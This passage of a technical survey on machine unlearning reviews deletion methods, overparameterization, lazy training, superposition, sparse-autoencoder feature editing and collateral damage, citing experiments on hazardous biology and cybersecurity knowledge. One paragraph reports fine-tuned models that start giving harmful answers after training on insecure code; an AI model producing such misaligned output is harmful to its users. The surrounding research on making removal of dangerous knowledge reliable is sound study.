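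The third result is weaker than the others because a smaller network might also fit the data. Switching off the unused neurons may not remove every trace of the larger dataset, as Block and colleagues say it does, because the remaining neurons keep the input weights they learned from all the data. A low neuron count therefore doesn't prove that the forgotten examples have no influence. The guarantees for networks also depend on freezing particular layers, which MinNorm-OG does not do.

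In one experiment, Block and colleagues trained a small network on retained points from a sine curve and forget points that all had the value 1.5. The table gives the median, over 20 trials, of the largest distance between the unlearned model's output and the sine curve.

| Method | 10 passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| Training on retained data | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
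| The same, with a penalty on parameter size | 3.38 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

MinNorm-OG did best, although an error of 0.84 is still large for a curve that ranges from −1 to 1. If the network had fit the data perfectly, gradient ascent would not have changed its weights. The trained network presumably had small errors left, which gradient ascent then amplified.

Another experiment shows how much a correct deletion can change a model. The full data contained the digits 0 and 1 in two colours, so a classifier had to learn their shapes. In the retain set, each digit had its own colour, and a model trained only on that set would learn the easier colour rule. After five passes with 1% of the retain set, MinNorm-OG's model followed the colour rule on 100% of the training images, compared with 90% for a combination of gradient ascent and training on the retain set. After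 ten passes, both reached 100%. This deletion destroys the original model's ability to recognize shapes, but it does no damage when measured against the retraining reference.

Gradient ascent can still work when gradients vanish. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that one properly scaled step closely approximates retraining on the retained data, for linear models and two-layer networks with high-dimensional data. They study classifiers that training has pushed towards the widest possible margin between classes. At such a solution, the parameters are a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients. The loss gradient for one example may be tiny, but its direction is still useful, so a scaled step can subtract that example's contribution. High-dimensional data helps because unrelated examples are nearly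 orthogonal, so subtracting one barely affects the others.

### Do language models fit their data exactly?

Language models don't fit their pretraining data exactly, because different documents continue the same words in different ways and no model can give every continuation a probability of one. The loss gradients on individual passages are therefore not all zero, and the original model may not be the best fit to the retained text. This means the result about zero gradients does not apply directly.

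A model can still memorize particular passages, especially after fine-tuning. On TOFU, for example, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model reproduced the reference answers almost perfectly before unlearning. Deleting facts that a benchmark added by fine-tuning is therefore much closer to the exact-fit case than deleting knowledge learned from the web, and a method may behave differently in the two settings.

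MinNorm-OG's definition of simplicity would also need care in a language model. A few hundred retained gradients span a tiny part of a space with billions of dimensions, so θ⊥ would include almost all of the parameter vector. Unless λ were very large, step 2 would shrink nearly the whole model. Block and colleagues tested only small networks and image classifiers. In a CIFAR-10 test that involved deleting colour information, all the methods, including theirs, preserved accuracy poorly.

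### Experiments on size and deletion

The most systematic test of width is *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (Alon and Dar, 2025). It covers two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, at 21 widths each, from 2% to 100% of the standard design, and a simpler three-layer network at 13 widths. Alon and Dar used five deletion methods and searched for good settings separately at each width, which took 64,656 deletion runs. Each run deleted between 200 and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet.

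Alon and Dar call a network overparameterized if it misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of its training images, and underparameterized if it misclassifies more than 10%. They consider two goals for deletion. For privacy, an attacker who sees the model's loss on an image should do no better than chance (50%) at telling whether the image was deleted or unseen. For bias removal, the model should stop giving the deleted images their old labels. In both cases, the model should stay accurate on the test set.

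Overparameterized networks usually achieved the better combination of deletion and test accuracy. Underparameterized ones sometimes had good privacy, but mainly because they had never memorized the images. A clear exception was a method that trains only on retained data while pushing many parameters to zero, which failed at bias removal in overparameterized networks. This is consistent with the analysis by Block and colleagues, since a network that already fits the retained images learns little from more training on them.

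To see how far the changes spread, Alon and Dar drew 300 planes through the space of possible images, each passing through one deleted and two retained training images. They compared the network's labels before and after deletion at 2,500 points on each plane. In overparameterized networks, labels usually changed more near the deleted images and less elsewhere.

This supports the idea that extra parameters make deletion more local, but it is weaker evidence about neighbouring knowledge. Distances in the planes are pixel distances, and two photographs of couches can be far apart in pixels yet produce similar activations. Test accuracy averages over all classes, so it can hide damage to the classes that lost images. The study also tested no networks wider than the standard width, so it doesn't show whether wider ones would do better.

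Evidence on language models is thinner. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compared models of different sizes before and after deletion. Before deletion, larger models reproduced the target text better, and word-for-word reproduction rose faster with size (fitted exponent 0.269) than the ability to answer paraphrased questions (0.111). If these exponents describe power laws, a model ten times as large would score about 1.9 times as high on the first measure and 1.3 times as high on the second. After deletion, forgetting was similar across sizes, but larger models performed better on retained data. That advantage could partly reflect better performance before deletion.

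*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that deletion from LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text, was less effective in the 13-billion-parameter version than in the 7-billion-parameter one, but did less damage to general abilities. The paper attributes the weaker deletion to more redundant storage in the larger model, and the smaller damage to more resilient internal representations. But the weaker deletion alone could explain the smaller damage.

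### How long do the gradients stay the same?

The argument that a larger network makes deletion safer also depends on the lazy regime, in which the network's gradients stay nearly constant during training. If they never changed, a developer could compute the gradients on the retained data once and use them for every later update. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that, under this condition, orthogonal gradient descent preserves the outputs on every stored training example, however many tasks follow.

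To test the assumption, they compared the ordinary method, which keeps the gradients computed when the network learned each task, with a version that also computes new gradients for earlier examples after every task. The table shows average forgetting in percentage points of accuracy. The second column is the number of trainable parameters divided by the average number of examples per task.

| Data | Parameters per example | Forgetting, old gradients | Forgetting, updated gradients |
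|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Photographs of birds | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Updating the gradients halved forgetting on the rotated digits, so the original gradients had gone out of date. Updating made no clear difference in the two more overparameterized cases, and Bennani and colleagues conclude that the gradients changed less in those cases. Forgetting was still 13 to 21 points, so stable gradients were not enough to prevent it. The theorem covers only stored training examples, while accuracy on a task also depends on examples outside the memory. The comparison across datasets is imperfect because the networks differed. For the birds, for instance, they froze a pretrained network's features and trained only a small classifier on top.

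In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a network's width from the effect of lazy training, in which the network's features barely change. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 split into successive tasks, and rescaled each network's output and learning rate with a number γ₀. Values near zero make training lazy, while a value of 1 lets the network learn new features at any width.

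Width reduced forgetting only when it also made training lazier. With γ₀ held at 1, wider networks forgot about as much as narrow ones. As γ₀ increased, forgetting stayed low at first and then rose sharply, at about the point where activations on old images also began to change substantially. Final accuracy was highest at a γ₀ of about 0.1 across all widths, because very lazy networks forgot little but also learned new tasks less well.

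This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about width. Graldi and colleagues cite one study in which wider networks forgot less and another in which longer training removed that benefit. Longer training lets the gradients change more, so the same network becomes less lazy. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that width helps in the lazy regime when training stops early, and cites an analysis in which the benefit shrinks as networks get wider.

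One continual-learning result may be more relevant to large pretrained models. When each task contained many classes, the features learned on the first task were useful for later ones, and the network changed them little afterwards. It became effectively lazy after the first task, even with a high γ₀, and extra width then reduced forgetting. Broad pretraining could have the same effect on a language model. Deletion also requires less stability than continual learning, because the gradients only have to stay stable between the original model and the unlearned one, not throughout training.

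However, fine-tuned language models are not reliably lazy. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa-base using LoRA and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters. They compared the fine-tuned model with a linearized version that used the pretrained gradients throughout. The table shows results for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Divergence measures the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities and is zero when these are identical.

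| Strength of penalty | Distance from pretrained parameters | Divergence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3 |

A strong penalty narrows the gap between fine-tuning and its linear approximation but still leaves a large one, although Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings the two close. A divergence of 0.54 is roughly the difference between predictions of 99% and 55%, and 0.32 is roughly the difference between 99% and 69%. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the divergence was smaller, at 0.21 without a penalty and 0.11 with the strongest. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also note that earlier work by Malladi and colleagues found lazy behaviour in only some fine-tuning tasks, and that a meaningful prompt was important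 for it. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) seeks to extend the lazy theory to pretrained networks, but its result is for networks of infinite width.

Deletion may move a model further from the lazy regime than ordinary fine-tuning does. RMU, for example, is designed to scramble the activations on forget-set text, and the gradients of later layers depend on those activations. The theory of repeated deletion by Shi and colleagues assumes the lazy regime, so it may not describe such methods well. Besides the nonlinear change described earlier, Cheng and Amiri found that most approximate methods appeared to reach a different kind of solution from retraining. This difference is weaker evidence against laziness, because a retrained network can start from different random parameters and so have different gradients from the start.

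A developer can check the assumption directly by computing the retained gradients before and after a trial deletion and measuring the angles between them. If the angles are large, the developer should recompute the gradients during deletion, whatever the model's size.

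## What does superposition do to separate directions?

Here, a feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. Networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. As a result, there may be no direction that represents only the knowledge a deletion method has to remove.

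### How features come to share dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress several features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. The outputs passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network's solution depended on how often the features occurred. When they were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

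In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a simpler case to explain why sharing can work. Three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. If only the first is present, with a value of 1, reading the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values. But if all three features are present with equal values, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, as it is when none are present, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

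Sharing works best when features are sparse, because sparse features rarely occur together. The ReLU removes small errors from outputs that should be zero. It doesn't correct the output for a feature that is present, so interference can still shift that output.

### 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores 65,536 features as directions of length 1. A result known as the Welch bound gives the smallest overlap that some pair must have. For d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine, ignoring its sign, of at least

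√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

Here that is about 0.0151, an angle of 89.1 degrees. Each overlap can be small, but there are many of them. We can find their total by putting the cosines between all pairs in a d × d table.

1. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to d.
2. The directions lie in m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues are nonzero.
3. The squared entries add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues. This total is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, which gives d²/m.
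4. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal and dividing by d leaves d/m − 1 for each feature.

With these numbers, each feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 15 on average. Random directions come close to this minimum, with a total of 16, although the largest overlap among the two billion pairs would be about 0.1.

A short original calculation shows how deleting one feature affects the others. Take an output that is linear in this layer's activations, and suppose deletion must change it by 1 when only feature F is present. The smallest update that does this lies along F's direction. When another feature is present alone, the update changes the output by that feature's cosine with F. The squares of these changes sum to about 15 over the other 65,535 features, so the typical (root-mean-square) change is about 1.5% of the intended one.

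No choice of update can bring the average total below 15, however the features are arranged. Let C be the sum of wwᵀ over all feature directions w. For a given feature, the update that does the least total damage to the others leaves a total squared change of 1/h − 1 across them, where h = wᵀC⁻¹w. The values of h add up to at most 4,096, so they average at most 1/16, and the totals therefore average at least 15.

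Exact protection is impossible once 4,096 of the retained features are linearly independent, because they leave no null space. Null-space methods also treat little-used directions as unused, but this doesn't help if the features are spread as evenly as possible. The squared overlaps of the retained features then add up to 15 along F's direction and 16 along every direction orthogonal to it, so no direction is close to unused. Real layers use some directions much more than others, which gives these methods more directions to treat as unused.

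### Why the usual cost is low

The damage to an input depends on how many features it contains. If k unrelated features are present, each with a value of 1, and their overlaps with F have random signs, the output typically changes by about 0.015 × √k.

| Features present | Typical change, with 1 intended for F |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 |
| 32 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 |
| 65,535 | 3.9 |

For an input with 32 features present, the side effect would be less than a tenth of the intended change, and later nonlinear steps might filter out part of it. If every feature were present, the side effect would be nearly four times the intended change. Sparsity keeps the side effect small without making the directions more orthogonal.

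These figures apply to unrelated features. Related features can overlap far more, and training may favour that. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), when features vary together, a network can arrange them so that interference reinforces the correct signal. Deleting one of these features would presumably weaken the others. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which the overlap represents how concepts relate. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) measures interference from both the features' directions and how the features are active together, because the directions alone do not show how often an overlap matters.

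The strength of a feature matters too. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a sequence of artificial tasks while replaying some old examples. They measured the length of each feature's activation vector and how much other features overlapped with it. Vectors shrank fastest for features that were both weak and highly overlapped, while strong features were more resistant even when they overlapped a lot. If deletion works the same way, it could damage rarely mentioned facts more easily than well-established ones. Their measure of overlap also rises when the other features' vectors get longer, so the increase they report over time doesn't necessarily mean that the directions moved closer together.

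### Overlapping activations with separate gradients

Retained features can fill the space of activations while leaving plenty of room in the space of parameters. The gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the outer product b xᵀ of the backward signal b and the input activation x. Multiplying two such gradients entry by entry and adding up the results gives

(b_f x_fᵀ) · (b_r x_rᵀ) = (b_f · b_r) × (x_f · x_r),

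where f stands for the forgotten input and r for the retained one. The cosine between the gradients is therefore the cosine between the backward signals multiplied by the cosine between the activations. If either is zero, the gradients are orthogonal.

Suppose the activations are (1, 0) for the forgotten input and (0.8, 0.6) for the retained one, so their cosine is 0.8. Let b now be the slope of the model's answer with respect to the layer's outputs, with b = (1, 0) for the forgotten input and b = (0, 1) for the retained one. An update that lowers the layer's first output by 1 for the forgotten input also lowers it by 0.8 for the retained input. But the retained answer stays the same because it depends only on the layer's second output.

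Gradients also span a much smaller share of the space available to them than activations do. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one gradient from each of 65,536 retained examples would span at most 0.4% of the weight space, whereas the activations from those examples could span all 4,096 input dimensions. Projecting against gradients can therefore leave a nonzero update where projecting against activations would leave none, but it protects the retained examples only to first order.

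In a language model, the gradients for two passages do not necessarily have a small cosine. Each gradient sums contributions from every position in its passage, so their dot product includes a term for every pair of positions, and many small terms can add up. Closely related questions may also have similar backward signals. Two questions with the same wording about different people could share both factors of the gradient, which might help explain why Chang and Lee found so much damage among questions with the same sentence pattern.

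### Removing a direction or silencing an output

*Hidden not Deleted* examines deletion in a network small enough to trace each feature. The network compresses 16 features into four dimensions and reconstructs them:

output = ReLU(UEx + b).

The encoder E maps the features x to the four hidden dimensions, the decoder U maps them back, and b is a list of constants called biases (unrelated to the backward signal b). Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others. The aim is to delete feature B and keep feature A. The experimenters set the cosine between the two features' encoder directions to a chosen value ρ.

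One possibility is a linear map P that removes B's direction v and leaves A's direction u unchanged. With both directions of length 1, such a map has an unavoidable cost:

1. Write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s, where s has length 1 and is orthogonal to v.
2. Apply P to both sides. Since Pu = u and Pv = 0, this gives u = √(1 − ρ²) Ps.
3. The vector Ps therefore has length 1/√(1 − ρ²), although s has length 1.

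So a linear map that removes one direction and keeps the other must amplify some input by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle θ between them. This equals 1/sin θ, the same factor by which protecting a retained input lengthens an update. The factor is 5.8 at 10 degrees and 1.0001 at about 89 degrees (a cosine of 0.015), so protecting a single slightly overlapping neighbour requires almost no amplification. When the directions are the same or exactly opposite, no linear map can remove one and keep the other.

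Accepting some error reduces the amplification, but a large reduction requires a large error. If the directions for A and B are 10 degrees apart and the map may amplify by at most a factor of 2, then the distance it moves A's direction plus 0.98 times the length it leaves of B's must be at least 0.65.

The main experiments gave A and B opposite directions. The table shows averages over 30 networks. The detection score is the chance that a random input containing B produces a higher B output than a random input without B. Ties count as half, so a score of 0.5 means no detection. LEACE removes the information a linear predictor could use while changing the activations as little as possible.

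| Intervention | Detection of B | Squared error on A | Squared error on all outputs except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Remove B's encoder direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Multiply B's output by 1/17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train B's output towards zero, encoder fixed | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Removing the shared direction more than doubled the error on A. Always outputting zero for A would give an error of about 0.041, so the network had effectively lost A along with B. Training B's output towards zero left the error on A unchanged, because each output has its own decoder weights and bias and the encoder was frozen.

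The deletion that left A alone also left B in the hidden dimensions. In a larger set of 100 networks, restoring only B's old bias raised the detection score from 0.505 to 0.815. With the threshold set to allow about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. Recovery was incomplete partly because A and B cancel on their shared axis. An input with only A at 0.3 makes the same contribution there as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no decoder can give the right value of B for both. This repair is also possible only if the old bias was saved before the deletion.

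Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value made B's output larger, but this was not a sign of recovery, because the output responded more strongly to A alone than to B alone. In networks with an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias raised detection only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before deletion.

When the encoder also learned, at the same rate as the decoder, B's encoder vector shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. A further test started from the suppressed networks and trained only the 15 other outputs. B's vector still shrank to 0.0025 when B appeared in the inputs, but it stayed at 0.2 when B was set to zero in every input. Since B was independent of the other features, its contribution only added noise to their outputs, and training reduced that noise by shrinking B's vector.

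Fine-tuning on retained data can therefore help to remove a feature in superposition. It could also weaken an untargeted feature that appears in the retained inputs if the training loss never measures the model's performance on that feature. Removal was still incomplete in this case. A flexible predictor based on decision trees detected B from the hidden dimensions with a score of 0.718, down from 0.931. Adding a little noise to those dimensions brought the score close to 0.5.

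*Hidden not Deleted* leaves open whether language models behave like its network, which differs from them in important ways. With 16 features in four dimensions, its Welch bound is 0.45, compared with 0.015 for a language model, so overlaps are much larger. Its features are also known in advance and independent of one another, and the main experiments forced two of them to be exact opposites. When networks learned their own encoders, A and B became nearly opposite in 5% of runs if they occurred independently and in 48% if they never occurred together.

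### Overlap in edited language models

Model editing gives a more direct view of overlap in large transformers. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, analyse ROME and related methods, which, like AlphaEdit, treat a weight matrix as a memory of keys and values. Each edit gives one key a new value while changing the values of existing keys as little as possible overall. After n edits, the value stored for another key k has changed by

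p(k₁, k) δ₁ + p(k₂, k) δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, k) δₙ.

Here δᵢ is the change that edit i was meant to make, and

p(kᵢ, k) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹k / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ),

with C the sum of kkᵀ over the existing keys. A p of 0 means the edit leaves the other key's value alone, while a p of 1 means that value receives the full change. The factor C⁻¹ already makes this the update with the least total damage to the existing keys, so any remaining interference is not due to a careless choice of direction.

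They computed p for all pairs among 128 facts in 11 models, from the GPT-2 family to Llama-3.1-8B. Most values were near zero, but every layer of every model had some that were clearly larger. Within a family, the values tended to cluster more tightly around zero in larger models, but some large overlaps persisted at every size. This fits the earlier argument that extra parameters separate unrelated knowledge more than related knowledge.

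For example, in the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues report that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in this layer would also make the model answer French for Bukovsky. They attribute such overlaps to related knowledge, but spelling may be a simpler explanation. Both surnames end in "kovsky", and another pair with a p of 1.00, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", ends in ".1". Editing methods of this kind usually take the key from the last piece of the subject's name, and in the first layer that piece has been combined very little with the rest of the name.

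Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Their formula shows that overlapping keys cause interference, but keys can overlap without superposition. A key combines many features, so two keys may overlap just because both subjects are Russian, even if every feature has its own dimension.

If each edit overlapped with a fact by 0.015 and the changes had random signs, the total after 100 edits would be about 15% of one intended change. ROME and MEMIT, a related method, break down after dozens or hundreds of edits. Slight, evenly spread overlaps are probably too weak to cause that, so the few large overlaps, or edits that push in a common direction, seem more likely causes. The coefficient p covers only the activation half of the product formula, and a stored value can change without affecting the answer if later layers don't respond to the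 change.

Ordinary fine-tuning offers some evidence that changes spread to overlapping features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Minegishi and colleagues on models that start giving harmful answers after training on insecure code. The theory is that strengthening the features needed for the code also strengthens nearby harmful ones. In a 2-billion-parameter model, removing the half of the training examples closest to toxic features cut the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. This worked better than removing the same number at random and about as well as filtering with a language model.

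### Deleting features with sparse autoencoders

If knowledge is stored as overlapping features, a developer could try to find the features and delete only those that encode the unwanted knowledge. Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding them. They learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. The weights are the features' activations, which cannot be negative in the versions described here.

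*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested this on hazardous biology in two small Gemma models. One feature responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. With that feature set to zero, the model still answered a question on the subject correctly with a probability above 99%. Setting it to about −20 whenever it was active made the model choose a wrong answer with similar confidence. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not drop until the value went below −30.

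Removing more knowledge of the subject required changing 10 to 20 features at once, and the side effects grew. At a similar level of forgetting, accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell more than with RMU, although predictions of general web text worsened less. In one model, pushing activations along random dictionary directions worked about as well as using the chosen features, so the disturbance may have mattered more than its direction. The method left the weights unchanged, so the model still contained the knowledge.

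Later work tried to make the interventions more selective. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) describes one method that holds particular features at fixed values under certain conditions and another that adapts its intervention to the input, with little reported damage to retained knowledge.

Selective editing clearly succeeded in a classifier that Marks and colleagues trained to recognize professions from text in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person inspected the features that influenced the classifier's decisions and switched off those unrelated to profession. In the smaller of two language models, this meant switching off 55 of 67 features, which raised accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off the same number of random features had no effect. In the larger model, accuracy on that group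 rose from 18.2% to 50.0%. The test involved only one dataset and one unwanted cue, and the features to keep concerned a single task, whereas unlearning in a language model has to preserve the rest of its knowledge.

Dictionary features can also fail to match the network's own features. Shi and colleagues give the example of a feature for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short", where a more specific feature activated instead. Deleting the general feature would miss that word.

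Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether selected features are better targets than random directions. They used LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in hidden words over several passes. Its layers have 4,096 dimensions and the dictionaries have 65,536 features, as in the example above. In each of three layers, they chose the 64 features most active on cybersecurity text relative to general text. They then trained LoRA matrices to shrink the activations within the span of those features while keeping the model's answers to MMLU questions. The table gives accuracy in percent at one strength of suppression.

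| Directions suppressed | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| 64 random directions | 32.4 | 62.2 |
| 64 random dictionary features | 30.2 | 61.7 |
| 64 selected features | 26.8 | 60.3 |

Selected features produced the most forgetting but also the most damage. Accuracy on hazardous biology, which was not a target, fell from about 66% to 61% with selected features and 64% with random directions. Seo and Kim also compared the two methods at strengths that left MMLU accuracy at 62.7% for both. Selected features then lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only 1.2 points more than random directions, a difference that chance could explain. The scores in the table were calculated by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. When the models had to write answers to 100 of the multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, both altered versions left at least 90%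 empty at these strengths, while the original model left none. The lower scores may therefore partly reflect damage to the model's ability to answer, not lost knowledge.

Their measurements suggest a problem with choosing directions by feature activation. Early in text generation, the selected features were more active on cybersecurity text, but general text had larger components along the same directions. This can happen when general text lies on the opposite side of a shared axis, as A and B do in *Hidden not Deleted*. The feature's activation on general text is then zero, because it cannot be negative, but suppressing the direction still removes part of that text's representation.

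A feature may therefore be more useful for identifying which inputs to change than for determining how to change them. Shi and colleagues describe evidence for this from a study by Cassano and colleagues of image generators, which tested methods that delete concepts by pushing their features to negative values. Between 43% and 61% of the resulting images had visible flaws, compared with 1% or 2% for the unmodified generators. For one method, using the features only to locate the concept and then replacing the affected patches of the image's internal representation reduced the share of flawed images from 57% to 16%.

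## Do shared representations cause the damage, and is some of it unavoidable?

So far, most of the evidence linking overlap to collateral damage in trained networks is correlational. Similar examples share more than their activations, so their other similarities could explain the damage. A direct test keeps the data and deletion method fixed and changes only how the network stores its knowledge.

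### Six models with graded separation

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models of 254 million parameters on the same English Wikipedia text, but separated biology from other knowledge to a different degree in each. They then applied the same three deletion methods to all six. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text.

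The separation comes from selective gradient masking, a training method that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves a small part of every layer for biology: one of the 32 heads that make up the layer's attention mechanism, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden neurons. Training then follows three rules:

- On a biology article, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the biology parameters change.
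- On a random 10% of other articles, the biology parameters are set to zero, so the network learns to manage without them.
- On the remaining 90%, training is normal and every parameter can change.

The first rule keeps biology out of the shared parameters, and the second keeps other knowledge from depending on the biology parameters.

Masking also affects unlabelled text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed the general technique of choosing which parameters learn from which data. In one experiment, they directed the updates for the word "California" to a single entry in the network's activations. After training, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" were also closely aligned with that entry, an effect they call absorption. Shilov's group found that once some parameters specialize in a subject, further text on that subject produces its largest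 relative gradients there, even without masking, which probably explains absorption.

Wybitul's team varied the separation by masking only during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Scattering the masked steps throughout training would have produced substantial separation even at low percentages, because of absorption. The team left the biology parameters in place afterwards and ran the deletion methods without any information about them.

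To check the separation, they averaged each test passage's final-layer activations and scaled the result to length 1. They then compared the resulting sets of points using Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score and two standard measures of the distance between distributions. By all three measures, biology moved further from other knowledge as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models form two groups of three.

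The intervention was not perfectly targeted. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the researchers call adjacent subjects, also diverged from unrelated subjects, though only a quarter to a third as much as biology did. Masking affected adjacent and unrelated subjects alike. The adjacent subjects probably diverged because articles on them contain some biology, which absorption draws into the biology parameters.

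### The cost at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues compared the models when average loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that each correct word or word fragment kept, on average, about 67% of its former probability. They measured collateral damage as the rise in each model's loss, from before deletion, on text that deletion should not have affected.

The first deletion method, WGA, combines the weighted gradient ascent mentioned earlier with training on retained data. The second, WDR, trains on retained data while pushing the parameters away from their original values. The third is RMU. The table shows how many times greater the damage was for the model without masking than for the most separated models.

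| Method | Unrelated subjects | Adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 | About 4 |
| WDR | About 1.3, with overlapping errors | Same order of models, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 | No clear order |

The adjacent subjects are the harder test, since they are closest to biology and none of the methods trained on them. RMU's damage was very small throughout, about a hundredth of WDR's for unrelated subjects, so its factor of four is a tiny difference in absolute terms. The RMU model with 20% masking was an exception to the pattern, because it did about as well as the most separated models although its activations were much less separated.

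The result for WGA is the most convincing, because the three most separated models were also the three least damaged. If chance alone had ordered the six models, this would have happened only one time in 20. But only one model was trained at each level. Each deletion was repeated five times, which shows how much the deletion varies but not how much a second training run would have differed. Variation between training runs could explain the irregular model.

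Wybitul's team acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. The clearest candidate is localization, the concentration of knowledge in particular parameters, which masking is designed to increase. Deletion might do less damage because the relevant parameters are easier to change separately, even if the activations still overlap. Interference theory predicts less damage in either case, because separating the activations or the parameters in use shrinks the dot product between forget and retained gradients. The experiment measured only activations, so it supports entanglement in the broad sense as a cause but doesn't separate the effect of shared representations from that of shared parameters.

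The models also had different losses before deletion, so an equal rise in loss may not mean that they lost the same amount of knowledge. Repeating the training several times at each level and measuring how much the gradients overlap before deletion would address most of these doubts.

### When a harmless step is impossible

Even if entanglement causes damage, a better method might avoid it. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, derive a condition for when a single small step cannot. Suppose the step must raise the forget loss by at least Q, must not raise the average retained loss, and can have a length of at most R. If the angle θ between the two loss gradients is below 90 degrees, then to first order such a step exists only when

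sin θ ≥ Q / (R‖g_f‖),

where ‖g_f‖ is the length of the forget gradient. (They state the condition as a limit on the gradients' dot product, which is equivalent.) The product R‖g_f‖ is the largest rise in forget loss that any step of length R could achieve. At 10 degrees, a harmless step can achieve at most 17% of it.

This is the same drawback that orthogonal projection has, since a protected update must be 1/sin θ times as long. A developer can usually cover the extra length by taking many short steps, though this risks more drift. Damage is unavoidable at every step length only when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, as they do, for example, when the forget and retain sets are identical.

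Methods that have access to only the forget set face a different limit. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that they cannot in general both match retraining closely and keep the model useful, unless the original model has memorized enough of its training data.

### A lower bound for image models

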